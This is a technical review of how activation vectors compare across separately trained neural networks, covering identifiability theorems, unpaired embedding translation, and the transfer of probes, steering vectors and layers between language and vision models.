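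The guarantees hold only if the solver finds the best solution, and the mappings require both models' vectors to have the same dimension. The experiments used approximate pullback distances, measured along straight lines and with eight decoders per model. To apply the method to a hidden layer of a language model, a researcher would have to choose a decoder and a way to measure changes in its output.

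### Translating text embeddings without pairs

Jha and colleagues' vec2vec learns to translate text embeddings from one model's space to another's. It trains a neural network to meet several goals. A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones, translating a vector there and back should return the original, and translation should preserve dot products between vectors, and therefore distances between unit vectors. In an ablation on one pair of models, removing any one of these goals reduced accuracy from 91% to almost zero.

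vec2vec works because many text models arrange their embeddings similarly on a sphere. In 20 translations among five models, with a million texts per model and none in common, it picked the correct vector from 8,192 candidates between 82% and 100% of the time. Some models with the same base architecture needed no translation because at least 99% of their vectors already matched. For the other pairs, a Gromov-Wasserstein baseline ranked the correct vector about 2,700th to 3,900th on average, compared with about 4,100th by chance.

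Accuracy was much less consistent on unfamiliar data, ranging from 1% to 100% on medical records depending on the pair of models. For translations to or from CLIP, whose training includes images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training the translators was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaces this training with a nearly rigid map:

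1. Centre both sets and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Group each set into about 20 clusters, and match the clusters by comparing the similarities between their centres. Repeat this 30 times to reduce the effect of bad matches.
3. Describe each text by its similarity to the matched centres, and pair it with an average of the 50 most similar texts in the other set.
4. Fit a Procrustes alignment to these approximate pairs, then repeatedly find new neighbours and refit.

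This method reached 96% to 100% accuracy on the same 20 translations. It used 60,000 texts and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU.

High accuracy doesn't imply a close geometric match, however, because the correct vector only has to be closer to the translated vector than the 8,191 others are. For the translation from the model E5 to GTR, Dar reports 96% accuracy but an average cosine similarity of only 0.51 between translated vectors and their true partners. Unit vectors with that similarity are about 0.99 apart, while perpendicular ones are 1.41 apart. A researcher who wants to know ε therefore still has to compute it on the recovered pairs.

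Matching images with text is harder. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) found non-trivial matches between vision and language models but left large-scale matching as an open problem. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a later method that matches clusters and then refines a rotation. In a rerun on the COCO dataset of captioned images, about 4% of candidates were closer than the correct one.

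This success doesn't always extend to other datasets. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), when one vision model was aligned with one language model, about 35% of candidates were closer than the correct one on two new image collections, where chance is 50%. A good alignment existed, since combining many models on COCO and reusing the result reduced this to about 1.5%. But the wrong maps scored better on the unpaired objective than rotations fitted to the true pairs, so a better solver wouldn't have fixed the problem. Testing the map on a few known pairs kept out of the search would reveal this kind of error.

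## What theory predicts and experiments find for trained networks

A training objective usually depends only on a network's outputs, so two training runs can do equally well with different activation vectors in their hidden layers. Identifiability theory concerns how different those vectors can be. For example, a layer is identifiable up to rotation if its vectors in any two perfectly trained copies of a network differ only by a rotation.

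### What training fixes at the last hidden layer

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies networks that turn their last hidden layer into probabilities with a softmax. Let f(x) be the activation vector at that layer for input x. Let g(y) be the vector of output weights for label y, which is a token in a language model and a class in an image classifier. The probability of y given x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary classifiers have this form.

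Suppose a second network, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. The ratio between the probabilities of any two labels a and b is then the same in both networks. Taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

If the last hidden layer has width M, we can choose M pairs of labels and make the difference vectors g(a) − g(b) the columns of a matrix G. The same pairs give a matrix G′ for the second network, so Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x). If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ is invertible and the same for every input.

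The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 easily meets this condition because its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer doesn't.

The map A does not have to preserve distances. In the earlier four-point example, network B stretched network A's vectors threefold along the horizontal axis, and the raw ε was 4. If network B also divides the horizontal coordinate of every output vector by three, it produces the same probabilities as network A. The theorem therefore predicts that ε will be 0 after whitening, but it does not determine the raw ε.

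This result assumes unlimited data and identical outputs. Roeder and colleagues tested how closely it holds in practice by training pairs of networks on limited data. With more data, larger networks and longer training, the activations in the two networks' last hidden layers came closer to being related by a linear map.

### Why similar outputs are not enough

In practice, two training runs don't give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probabilities to the second's, averaged over the first distribution. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that two networks can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map relates their last hidden layers.

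A small version of their construction has four labels and two neurons. Network A maps pictures of cats to (1, 0), dogs to (0, 1), lorries to (−1, 0) and cars to (0, −1). Network B swaps the positions of the dogs and the lorries. In both networks, each label's output vector has length ρ and points in the same direction as the activation vector of its pictures. The following table shows the effect of increasing ρ.

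| ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | ε as a share of the diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.12 | 29% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00045 | 29% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 0.00000004 | 29% |

The activation vectors are the same in every row. Cats and dogs are 1.41 apart in A and 2 apart in B, and no linear map can undo the swap. As ρ grows, both networks give almost all the probability to the correct label, so they differ only in how they divide the rest among the wrong labels. The KL divergence gives those labels almost no weight.

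So two classifiers can both have almost no training error and still arrange the classes differently. Nielsen and colleagues found that some networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, performed similarly but had very different representations. The reason appears to be much the same as in the construction.

They also define a distance between output distributions, d_LLV, for which closeness does imply similar representations. It is based on how the log-probability ratios between labels vary across inputs, and how those between inputs vary across labels. Using logarithms keeps unlikely labels in the comparison. For a picture of a cat, the log-probability of "dog" differs between A and B by exactly ρ, so the disagreement remains measurable as the KL divergence approaches zero.

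If two networks are within η of each other in d_LLV, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mη. Because this dissimilarity ignores certain linear maps, even a very small η doesn't guarantee a small ε between the unwhitened vectors. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned distributions that were closer in d_LLV and representations that were more alike.

### Extending the theory to earlier layers

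Researchers often want to compare layers in the middle of a network, whose vectors pass through several nonlinear steps before they affect the output. Nelson and colleagues cover this case. Split a network at the chosen layer into an earlier part u and a later part v, so that its output for x is v(u(x)). The layer is nearly identifiable up to rigid maps, with a tolerance of δ, if any two perfectly trained runs u and u′ have a rigid map h such that

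‖u(x) − h(u′(x))‖ ≤ δ

for all inputs except a set of probability zero. This δ is the quantity that Nelson and colleagues call ε.

Their theorem gives δ = c_D·√(2L + L²)·Δ, where D is the width of the layer, Δ is the diameter of its set of activation vectors and c_D is a constant that depends only on D. It has three main assumptions:

- All perfectly trained runs give the same output for the same input.
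- The later part v is smooth and invertible, and changes short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, up or down.
- The activation vectors fill a convex region, so the straight line between any two of them stays inside it.

The first assumption is realistic for networks trained to minimise squared error, because the best possible output for each input is the average target, which is unique. For example, masked autoencoders, which reconstruct images with missing parts, meet this assumption even though perfect reconstruction is impossible.

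The proof has five steps:

1. Since v(u(x)) = v′(u′(x)), applying v and then the inverse of v′ turns u(x) into u′(x). Call this combined map T.
2. Each of the two maps changes short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)².
3. Because the region is convex, we can divide the line between any two vectors into short steps and add them up. The same factor therefore applies to long distances.
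4. No distance exceeds Δ, so T changes none by more than (2L + L²)Δ.
5. The square-root theorem for bounded sets then provides a rigid map that stays within c_D·√(2L + L²)·Δ of T.

Step 4 predicts that relative ε is at most 2L + L². The next table gives this bound and the resulting bound on the gap for a layer with three neurons, where c₃ is about 18.8.

| L | Bound on ε, as a share of the diameter | Bound on the gap, in diameters |
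|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21% | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 0.27 |

With L = 0.1, the bound on the gap is larger than the diameter, so it guarantees nothing. Even for a single neuron, the formula gives 1.15 diameters. The bound on ε is more useful but still weak, since the unrelated 4,096-dimensional sets in the section on baselines had a relative ε of only about 8%.

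An L of 0.1 is also optimistic, because it requires the later part of the network to preserve short distances to within about 10% in every direction and at every point. Nelson and colleagues argue that weight decay, residual connections and some kinds of normalisation push networks towards this condition, but acknowledge that it is difficult to test.

### Where the assumptions fail

Convexity matters because the second assumption concerns only short distances. If the activation vectors form separate clusters, T could preserve every distance within each cluster and still move the clusters relative to one another. Texts are discrete, so a language model's activation vectors are isolated points and can't literally fill a convex region.

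Nelson and colleagues also leave a gap when they apply the theorem to earlier layers of language models and classifiers. They treat the last hidden layer as the output, but Roeder and colleagues' result fixes that layer only up to a linear map A. The map between the two runs' earlier layers therefore applies v, then A, then the inverse of v′, so any stretching by A adds to the distortion. If A stretches one direction threefold, the two earlier layers may also differ by a threefold stretch, even when L is 0.

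We can avoid this problem by treating the log-probability ratios as the output, because these are identical in two perfectly trained runs. But the output weights then become part of v, and L must also account for their distortion.

### A test on small autoencoders

The bound is too loose to use as a guarantee, but it predicts that two runs will match more closely as L falls. Nelson and colleagues tested this prediction on MNIST's handwritten digits, using autoencoders that compress each image to two numbers and reconstruct it.

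They controlled L through the activation function, which multiplies negative values by a factor called the leak. Each layer's weight matrix was orthogonal, so the three-layer decoder could change distances by a factor of at most 1/leak³. This limit is 8 for a leak of 0.5, about 1.37 for a leak of 0.9 and exactly 1 for a leak of 1. For each of six leaks, they trained ten pairs of autoencoders from different random starting points. They excluded 11 of the 60 pairs because one or both autoencoders reconstructed images poorly.

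The average gap after the best rigid alignment shrank towards zero as the estimated L fell. This pattern held for both the average and the largest L over 1,000 images, and also in autoencoders trained on one digit at a time. Reconstruction was imperfect throughout, but the theorem does not require it to be perfect.

This is good evidence for the trend but not for the size of the bound, because the fitted curve had two free parameters. The result at a leak of 1 is also unsurprising, because the whole network is then linear and the decoder preserves distances exactly, so two well-trained runs should differ by little more than a rotation or reflection.

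### Measured gaps between pretrained networks

Nelson and colleagues also aligned pairs of existing networks. For each pair, they fitted several kinds of map from one network's activation vectors to the other's, then divided the average remaining gap by the diameter.

| Pair | Reordering neurons and flipping signs | Rigid map and one scale factor | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two runs | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
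| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Pythia-160M is a small language model and ResNet-18 is an image classifier. One of the two masked-autoencoder pairs compares models of different sizes.

These figures are average gaps after alignment, whereas ε is the largest change in distance between any two inputs. The distance between two inputs changes by at most the sum of their gaps, so the average gap limits the average change. For the two Pythia runs, the average change is at most 30% of the diameter after scaling, but ε could be greater.

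A gap of 0.150 is hard to judge without a baseline. A scale factor of zero would move every vector to the centre of the other set, leaving a gap equal to the average distance from that centre. If a few outliers make the diameter large, this distance could be only 0.2 diameters, which would make 0.150 a poor match. Nelson and colleagues also fitted the maps and measured the gaps on the same data, which favours the linear map because it has the most free parameters.

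The results in the table don't quite follow the theory. For Pythia, the theory predicts agreement only up to a linear map, yet a general linear map fits barely better than a rigid one. For the masked autoencoders, the theory predicts a nearly rigid match, but a general linear map reduces the gap by about two thirds in one pair and half in the other.

The Pythia result may arise because training usually penalises large weights. A run could stretch one direction of the last hidden layer by a factor s and shrink the output weights in that direction by the same factor. A penalty such as s² + 1/s² is smallest at s = 1, so separate runs would tend to end up with similar stretches and differ mainly by a rotation.

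The figures for Pythia and ResNet-18 cover only the last hidden layer, so they don't test the theorem's claim about earlier layers of language models.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the data

Two runs can match each other without matching the factors that produced the data, such as the position and size of an object in an image. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs statistical identifiability, and recovery of the underlying factors structural identifiability. They prove a version of structural identifiability under the stronger assumptions of perfect reconstruction, independent factors, and data that change almost in proportion to the factors. A white square sliding across a black image roughly meets the last condition, because equal movements change equal numbers of pixels.

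One method whitens the activation vectors and then rotates them with independent component analysis (ICA), so that each axis may correspond to one factor. It was tested on a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. A classifier used the resulting vectors to detect which cells had an altered gene, in batches of images it had not seen in training. For the gene MTOR, the classifier scored 0.705 with the ICA rotation and 0.679 with a random rotation, where 0.5 is chance.

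The two sets of rotated vectors are exactly isometric, so ε between them is 0. The classifier still performed differently because it makes decisions from one coordinate at a time.

### Random rotations between seeds

If training doesn't favour any orientation, separate runs should differ by an arbitrary rotation. McCann (2026), an independent researcher, tested this in the forum post *Features of SAEs are universal*, using nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. McCann took the measurements with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation vector from a small number of learned directions.

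A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy usually reconstructed the other copies' activation vectors poorly. At most layers its explained variance was negative, so predicting the average vector would have been more accurate. Applying a Procrustes rotation to the other copies' vectors raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations looked random. A standard measure of the difference between a random rotation in 512 dimensions and no rotation has an expected value of √(2 × 512) = 32, and the average in the experiment was 31.99. The angles of the rotations also followed the distribution expected for random ones.

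However, high explained variance doesn't show that the copies arrange individual inputs in the same way. In the same experiment, random vectors with the right mean and covariance had an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Much of the improvement could therefore come from lining up the directions in which the vectors vary most. A random-looking rotation doesn't imply a good match either, because the best rotation between two unrelated sets can also look random.

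McCann didn't report ε or the Procrustes gap. Both would be easy to compute from the recorded activations, and nine copies would give 36 values of ε, one for each pair, without further training.

The orientation also seems to change during training. At one layer of one copy, a sparse autoencoder failed when moved between an early checkpoint and the final one (explained variance −0.86) but worked much better after a rotation (0.73). The post treats this single comparison as its least certain result.

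Other methods for connecting separately trained networks don't assume that their activations differ only by a rotation. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), brings together fourteen pieces of work on the problem. Some describe each input by its angles to a set of shared examples, because rotating or rescaling a space leaves those angles unchanged. Others use distances, or the overall distribution of the vectors.

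### Models of different sizes and families

Roeder and colleagues' theorem requires two models to have equal output probabilities, so it doesn't apply to language models with different vocabularies. Models in one family usually share a vocabulary, but larger ones predict text better, so their output probabilities differ too. Evidence about how activations compare across model sizes and families therefore has to come from experiments.

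Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared token embeddings across models of different sizes within the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Token embeddings are the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first block. For the same 20,000 tokens in each model, they computed all pairwise cosine similarities and correlated the results between models.

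The correlations were high for most pairs in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, and close to 1 between a Llama 3 model and its instruction-tuned version. They were low for Gemma 2, and Lee and colleagues couldn't explain why without knowing more about how Google trained the models.

The larger Llama 3 models use separate vectors for reading tokens and for predicting them. Their output vectors correlated strongly with those of other model sizes, but their input vectors did not. This is consistent with the theory. Roeder and colleagues prove that training also determines the output vectors up to a linear map, but their theorem doesn't cover the input vectors. The theorem doesn't guarantee the strong correlations, though, because a linear map can change the angles between vectors.

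Lee and colleagues also expressed each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and compared the weights across models. The weights were similar for most tokens. For some they were not similar at all, possibly because those tokens hardly occurred in the training data and kept their random starting vectors.

Cosine similarities ignore the lengths of the embeddings, and the neighbour weights relate each embedding only to those near it, so neither result determines ε. Both also describe tokens without context, so two models could have matching embeddings for "bank" but represent the word differently in a sentence about a river.

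Agreement between model families appears weaker. An informal experiment in another forum post compared models with one to three billion parameters on 10,000 texts. With a version of CKA that corrects for sample size, the best pair of layers scored 0.91 for two Llama models, but only about 0.2 for models from different families.

The same experiment trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property of a text from activation vectors, and used a linear map to transfer it to another model. A probe for sports news was 97% accurate when transferred between the two Llama models and 71% accurate between a Gemma model and a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe for positive or negative sentiment fell to about chance between the Gemma and Qwen models. They were the only pair from different families on which the post tested probes. Neither CKA nor probe accuracy measures ε.

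### Networks trained on different views

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Social-JEPA*) tested whether two networks' activation vectors would agree if each network was trained on views of the same objects from a different angle. They used joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict the activation vector of one part of an image from another part. In the main experiment, they trained one network on photographs of toys taken from the front and the other on photographs taken from 160 degrees around. The networks shared no weights or training images.

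The abstract describes the two sets of vectors as related by "an approximate linear isometry", but the map used in the experiment was a general linear one, fitted after standardising each coordinate. It explained 89% of the variance on toys held out from the fit. Its condition number, the ratio between its largest and smallest stretch, was 1.68, compared with 1 for a rotation combined with a single scale factor.

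With the best overall scale factor, a map with a condition number of 1.68 changes distances by at most (1.68 − 1)/(1.68 + 1), or about 25%. The map alone could therefore account for a relative ε of up to about 25%, and the 11% of variance it doesn't explain could increase ε further.

Zhang and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.872 between the two networks' distances. But they applied the inverse of the fitted map before computing one set of distances, which removes the stretching that a test for isometry should detect. Comparing the distances without this step would have tested the claim in the paper's abstract.

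Their theory doesn't predict an isometry either. If a JEPA predicts perfectly, it will still do so after any invertible linear map is applied to its vectors, as long as the predictor is changed to match. Zhang and colleagues suggest that normalisation and weight penalties discourage extreme stretching, which would favour maps close to rotations.

A linear map can explain much of the variance even when two sets of activations agree little. In a control experiment, Zhang and colleagues scrambled all the pixels in the images, and the map still explained 62% of the variance, although the correlation between distances fell to 0.28. The fit also depended on correct pairing. Mismatching 10% of the pairs raised the condition number from 1.68 to about 14, so a few pairing errors can make two sets related by a nearly rigid map look badly stretched.

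The comparisons between training methods are less reliable. For JEPAs on the image collection ImageNet, the paper gives the variance explained as 87% in one table and 49% in another. It also lists identical ImageNet figures for two other methods, DINO and iBOT. On the toy photographs, the contrastive method MoCo v3 reached 99% and the JEPA reached 89%, so these results don't show that predictive training produces the closest match.

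## What a small or large ε shows about shared representations

Researchers usually compare activation vectors to find out whether two networks compute the same thing or have learned the same features. Knowing ε isn't enough to answer either question, because two networks can have identical outputs and a large ε, or different outputs and an ε of 0.

### Identical outputs, different distances

Suppose one layer of network A maps three inputs to (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the next step is linear. Network B is a copy of A that multiplies the first coordinate by 100 at this layer and divides it by 100 in the next step. Both networks give the same output for every input, but the distances are 3, 4 and 5 in A, and 300, 4 and about 300 in B. Even with the best scale factor, ε is 57% of B's diameter. Any other invertible map that the next step undoes also leaves the outputs unchanged and can change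 the distances, as in the earlier argument for whitening.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every hidden layer that a two-layer linear network can use for a given task. Braun, Grant and Saxe also took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and adjusted its activations for 1,024 training images until the table of activations looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero is a simpler change, and it can alter the distances between activation vectors by any amount without affecting the output.

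*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so two systems could carry out the same calculation, one of them on encrypted numbers, with no visible similarity between their intermediate states.

Transformers allow less freedom because their blocks usually normalise a vector before using it. A common method divides the vector h by its length and multiplies it by a constant. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that the next linear step can then undo a matrix M only if M is a rotation or reflection combined with one scale factor. To see why, suppose a linear step L restores the normalised vector, so LMh/‖Mh‖ = h/‖h‖ for every h. Then LM only rescales each h. A linear map that does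 this must use the same factor for every vector, so ‖Mh‖/‖h‖ is constant and M preserves shape.

In such a model, the stretch by 100 would change the output. So if ε between two transformers is still large after scaling, a change of coordinates alone can't explain it. But separately trained networks can still produce the same outputs when no change of coordinates maps one network's activation vectors to the other's.

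### Identical distances, different outputs

If two networks are identical up to layer 20, ε at that layer is 0 even if their later layers differ. Swapping two rows of one network's output weights could make it output "dog" wherever the other outputs "cat", without changing ε at layer 20. A small ε also doesn't show that the earlier layers computed the vectors in the same way. One network might add two numbers digit by digit while another looks up a memorised answer, yet both could produce the same vectors.

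Murphy and Brostow found a milder version of this mismatch in real models. For each word or image class, they computed a J-lens vector, the direction in which a small change to a layer's activations most increases the model's tendency to output that word or class. When vision models were trained without labels, their activations aligned with those of other models, but their J-lens vectors did not. With a classifier attached, the nearest-neighbour overlap of their J-lens vectors was 0.140, below the 0.174 of a baseline with random weights.

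In simulations of linear networks, Braun and colleagues also tested how well linear regression could predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. The result depended mainly on which type of solution each network used and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

### Features that barely affect distances

A feature is a property of the input that the activation vectors represent, such as whether a sentence is a question. Suppose network A adds 0.5 for questions and −0.5 for statements along a direction it uses for nothing else, and network B is a copy of A without this feature. If a question and a statement are 10 apart in B, they are √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05 apart in A. If no two vectors in B are less than 10 apart, ε is at most 0.05, or 0.5% of the shortest distance.

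Even when ε is small, a linear probe can separate questions from statements perfectly in network A but may do no better than chance in network B. This is possible because a feature of size s adds only about s²/(2D) to a distance D, so halving the feature's size quarters its effect.

Even many weak features can be hard to notice. If A has 100 of them, each splitting the inputs at random into two halves, two inputs differ in about 50 of them, which increases a distance of 10 to about 12.2. Most distances of 10 grow by a similar amount, so rescaling removes most of the change. A pair that differs in 40 or 60 of the features then has an error of only about 3%.

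A feature's strength in the activations can also be a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network trained to classify its inputs by two independent features, one an easy, linear function of the input and the other a hard, nonlinear one. The network classified new inputs perfectly by both, yet at the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Since the mean squared distance between vectors is proportional to the variance, removing the hard feature would shorten the root mean square distance by about 2.5%, and removing the easy one by at least 29%.

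This difference distorted comparisons between networks. In representational similarity analysis, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard features even resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

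The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed it. It also arises because a nonlinear feature can have several representations that no linear map relates, so separate training runs may produce different ones. The original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), also showed that transformers represent features more strongly if they output them earlier in a sequence. A small ε may therefore reflect agreement mainly on features that are simple or learned early.

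### New inputs and ambiguous meanings

A match on one sample of inputs may not extend to others. Suppose a pixel is black in every training image. Changing the weights that lead from it does not change the activations on those images, so ε between the original and altered networks is 0. On images where the pixel is not black, ε can take any value. Braun and colleagues changed such weights in networks trained on handwritten digits, and the altered networks made more errors on noisy images.

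Results for language models also depend on the sample. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted linear maps between three models using neutral sentences. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral sentences, but only 13% to 47% on texts about truthfulness or sentiment. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) scores individual images by how similarly vision models represent them. Choosing images by this score changed how well vision models aligned with language models.

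Even a perfect match does not determine what the vectors represent. Suppose every picture of a camel in the sample shows a desert, and no other picture does. One network may detect camels and the other deserts, yet ε could be 0. Adding pictures of camels in zoos and of deserts without camels would distinguish the two networks. Philosophers call this general difficulty the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* raises it against claims of convergence. The paper proposes studying how a system uses its representations in a task, as well as how well they align.

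Symmetry creates another ambiguity. If the vectors for north, east, south and west form a square, moving each label to the next corner leaves all the distances unchanged. Syrota and colleagues proved that such symmetry makes the alignment ambiguous when the vectors are not paired. Even when they are paired, one network's later layers could process its "north" vector the way the other network's later layers process "east".

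### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Minyoung Huh and three colleagues suggested in 2024 that capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures and types of data differ. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are different shadows of the same world.

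The main evidence was nearest-neighbour overlap between vision and language models, which tended to rise with capability. A small ε would be stronger evidence only in that it limits how much the distances between inputs can differ across the two networks. Even perfect overlap doesn't limit this, since three inputs at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as three at 0, 1 and 30. But ε can be small relative to the diameter even when the networks share no nearest neighbours, as in the earlier six-input example. To show that geometry converges at every scale, a study would need both measures to improve with capability by more than their shuffled baselines do.

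Current evidence, including the disputed recalibrated scores of Gröger and colleagues, supports convergence in neighbours better than in distances. Under stricter distance matching, You and colleagues found weaker agreement. They found the same in models of video and text, and when they replaced Euclidean distance with one that adapts to the local spread of the vectors.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, across language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. The two CKA figures are hard to compare without a shuffled baseline for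 each.

Lampinen and colleagues consider two explanations for why networks' representations converge. Networks may share mainly the easiest features, which dominate every network's activations. The more optimistic explanation is that efficient computation and the dynamics of learning may leave only a few good ways to represent the world. Distances alone can't distinguish these explanations, because strong shared features would make ε small in both cases.

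### Transferring probes and steering vectors

A more direct test is to transfer a probe or steering vector from network A to network B and check whether it still works. The researcher first fits a map between the two layers on paired activations. A probe trained on A can then classify B's activation vectors once they are mapped into A's space. A steering vector, which is a displacement that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, must instead be mapped from A to B.

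If a rotation relates layers A and B, a probe's weight vector and a steering vector transfer from A to B in the same way. If B instead stretches A's first coordinate threefold, a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (1/3, 1), while a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (3, 1). Using the same map to transfer both is therefore correct only if the layers match up to a rotation.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fitted affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) between models of different sizes in the same family. On eight classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M's mapped vectors as a probe trained directly on the larger model. Steering was less consistent. When vectors that made one Gemma 2 model answer in a chosen language were mapped to the other model, they worked almost as well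 as that model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. They tended to work better for more common languages.

Transfer also varied by type of feature. Between two GPT-2 models, features tied to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features tied to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Both an average score and ε can hide this difference.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*) used a map fitted on ten million tokens to transfer steering vectors from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how strongly the larger model preferred one answer over the other. On most tasks, its preferences under transferred vectors correlated highly with those under its own vectors. But both sets of preferences came from the same model on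 the same questions, so they would correlate even if neither vector had any effect. A stricter test would compare how much each vector changed the unsteered model's preferences. Bello and colleagues mention concurrent work that found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

Lee and colleagues fitted their map on the models' output vectors instead of their activations. They used it to transfer steering vectors from Llama 3 models with one and three billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter model, where the transferred vectors mostly had effects similar to those of the model's own steering vectors.

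Transfer between model families is harder because the training data and tokenisers differ. Sadeghi and Becker tested it with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 12,800 neutral texts to fit the maps. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance. Transferred steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. But nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The probes' scores were also close to their maximum, which makes losses look smaller. On a scale that corrects for this, probes still did better in nine of the 12 comparisons.

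A successful probe can't replace a steering test. Within each model, Sadeghi and Becker compared the probe direction that best detected truthfulness with the difference between the average vectors for true and false answers. When both affected unrelated text equally, steering with the probe direction changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference.

### Exchanging layers

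The most demanding of these tests runs an input through the first layers of one network, maps the result, and continues through the last layers of another. Chen and colleagues trained their maps to reproduce activations, not to predict tokens, so the maps had little chance to learn the task themselves. The following table gives the loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token. The percentages compare the combination with the model that supplied the last layers.

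| First layers from | Last layers from | Loss of the second model alone | Loss of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 (+8%) |

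An increase of 0.92, as in the fifth row, means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.5. In five of the six rows, the combined model did clearly worse than the smaller model alone. The exception, GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium, almost equalled the smaller model. These layers have enough in common for the combined models to predict text, but the layers aren't interchangeable.

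### Rotations compared with general linear maps

If a rotation transfers vectors as well as a general linear map does, the map doesn't need to stretch them. Murphy and Brostow compared the two using J-lens vectors. For pairs of language models from different families, they fitted each map on 6,000 words, then steered the receiving model with transferred vectors for 300 others. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they correlated each transferred vector's effects on 2,499 other words with those of the receiving model's own vector. They also transferred vectors to SDXL, an image generator, and in both directions between language models and image classifiers that had not been trained on text.

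| Transfer and measure | Rotation | General linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, middle layers: correlation of side effects | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Between language models, late layers: correlation of side effects | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Language model to SDXL: images that show the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier: rise in the class's relative score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
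| Image classifier to language model: rise in the word's relative score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

The rotation achieved 83% to 92% of the general linear map's result in every row. For the image classifiers, though, both maps had less than 30% of the effect of the receiver's own vector.

Between language models, a third kind of map did almost as well as the general map, scoring 0.84 in the middle layers and 0.77 in the late ones. It whitens the first model's vectors, rotates them and then gives them the second model's covariance. The general map's advantage therefore comes mostly from rescaling axes. Such rescaling would increase ε between the original vectors, but whitening both sets would hide it.

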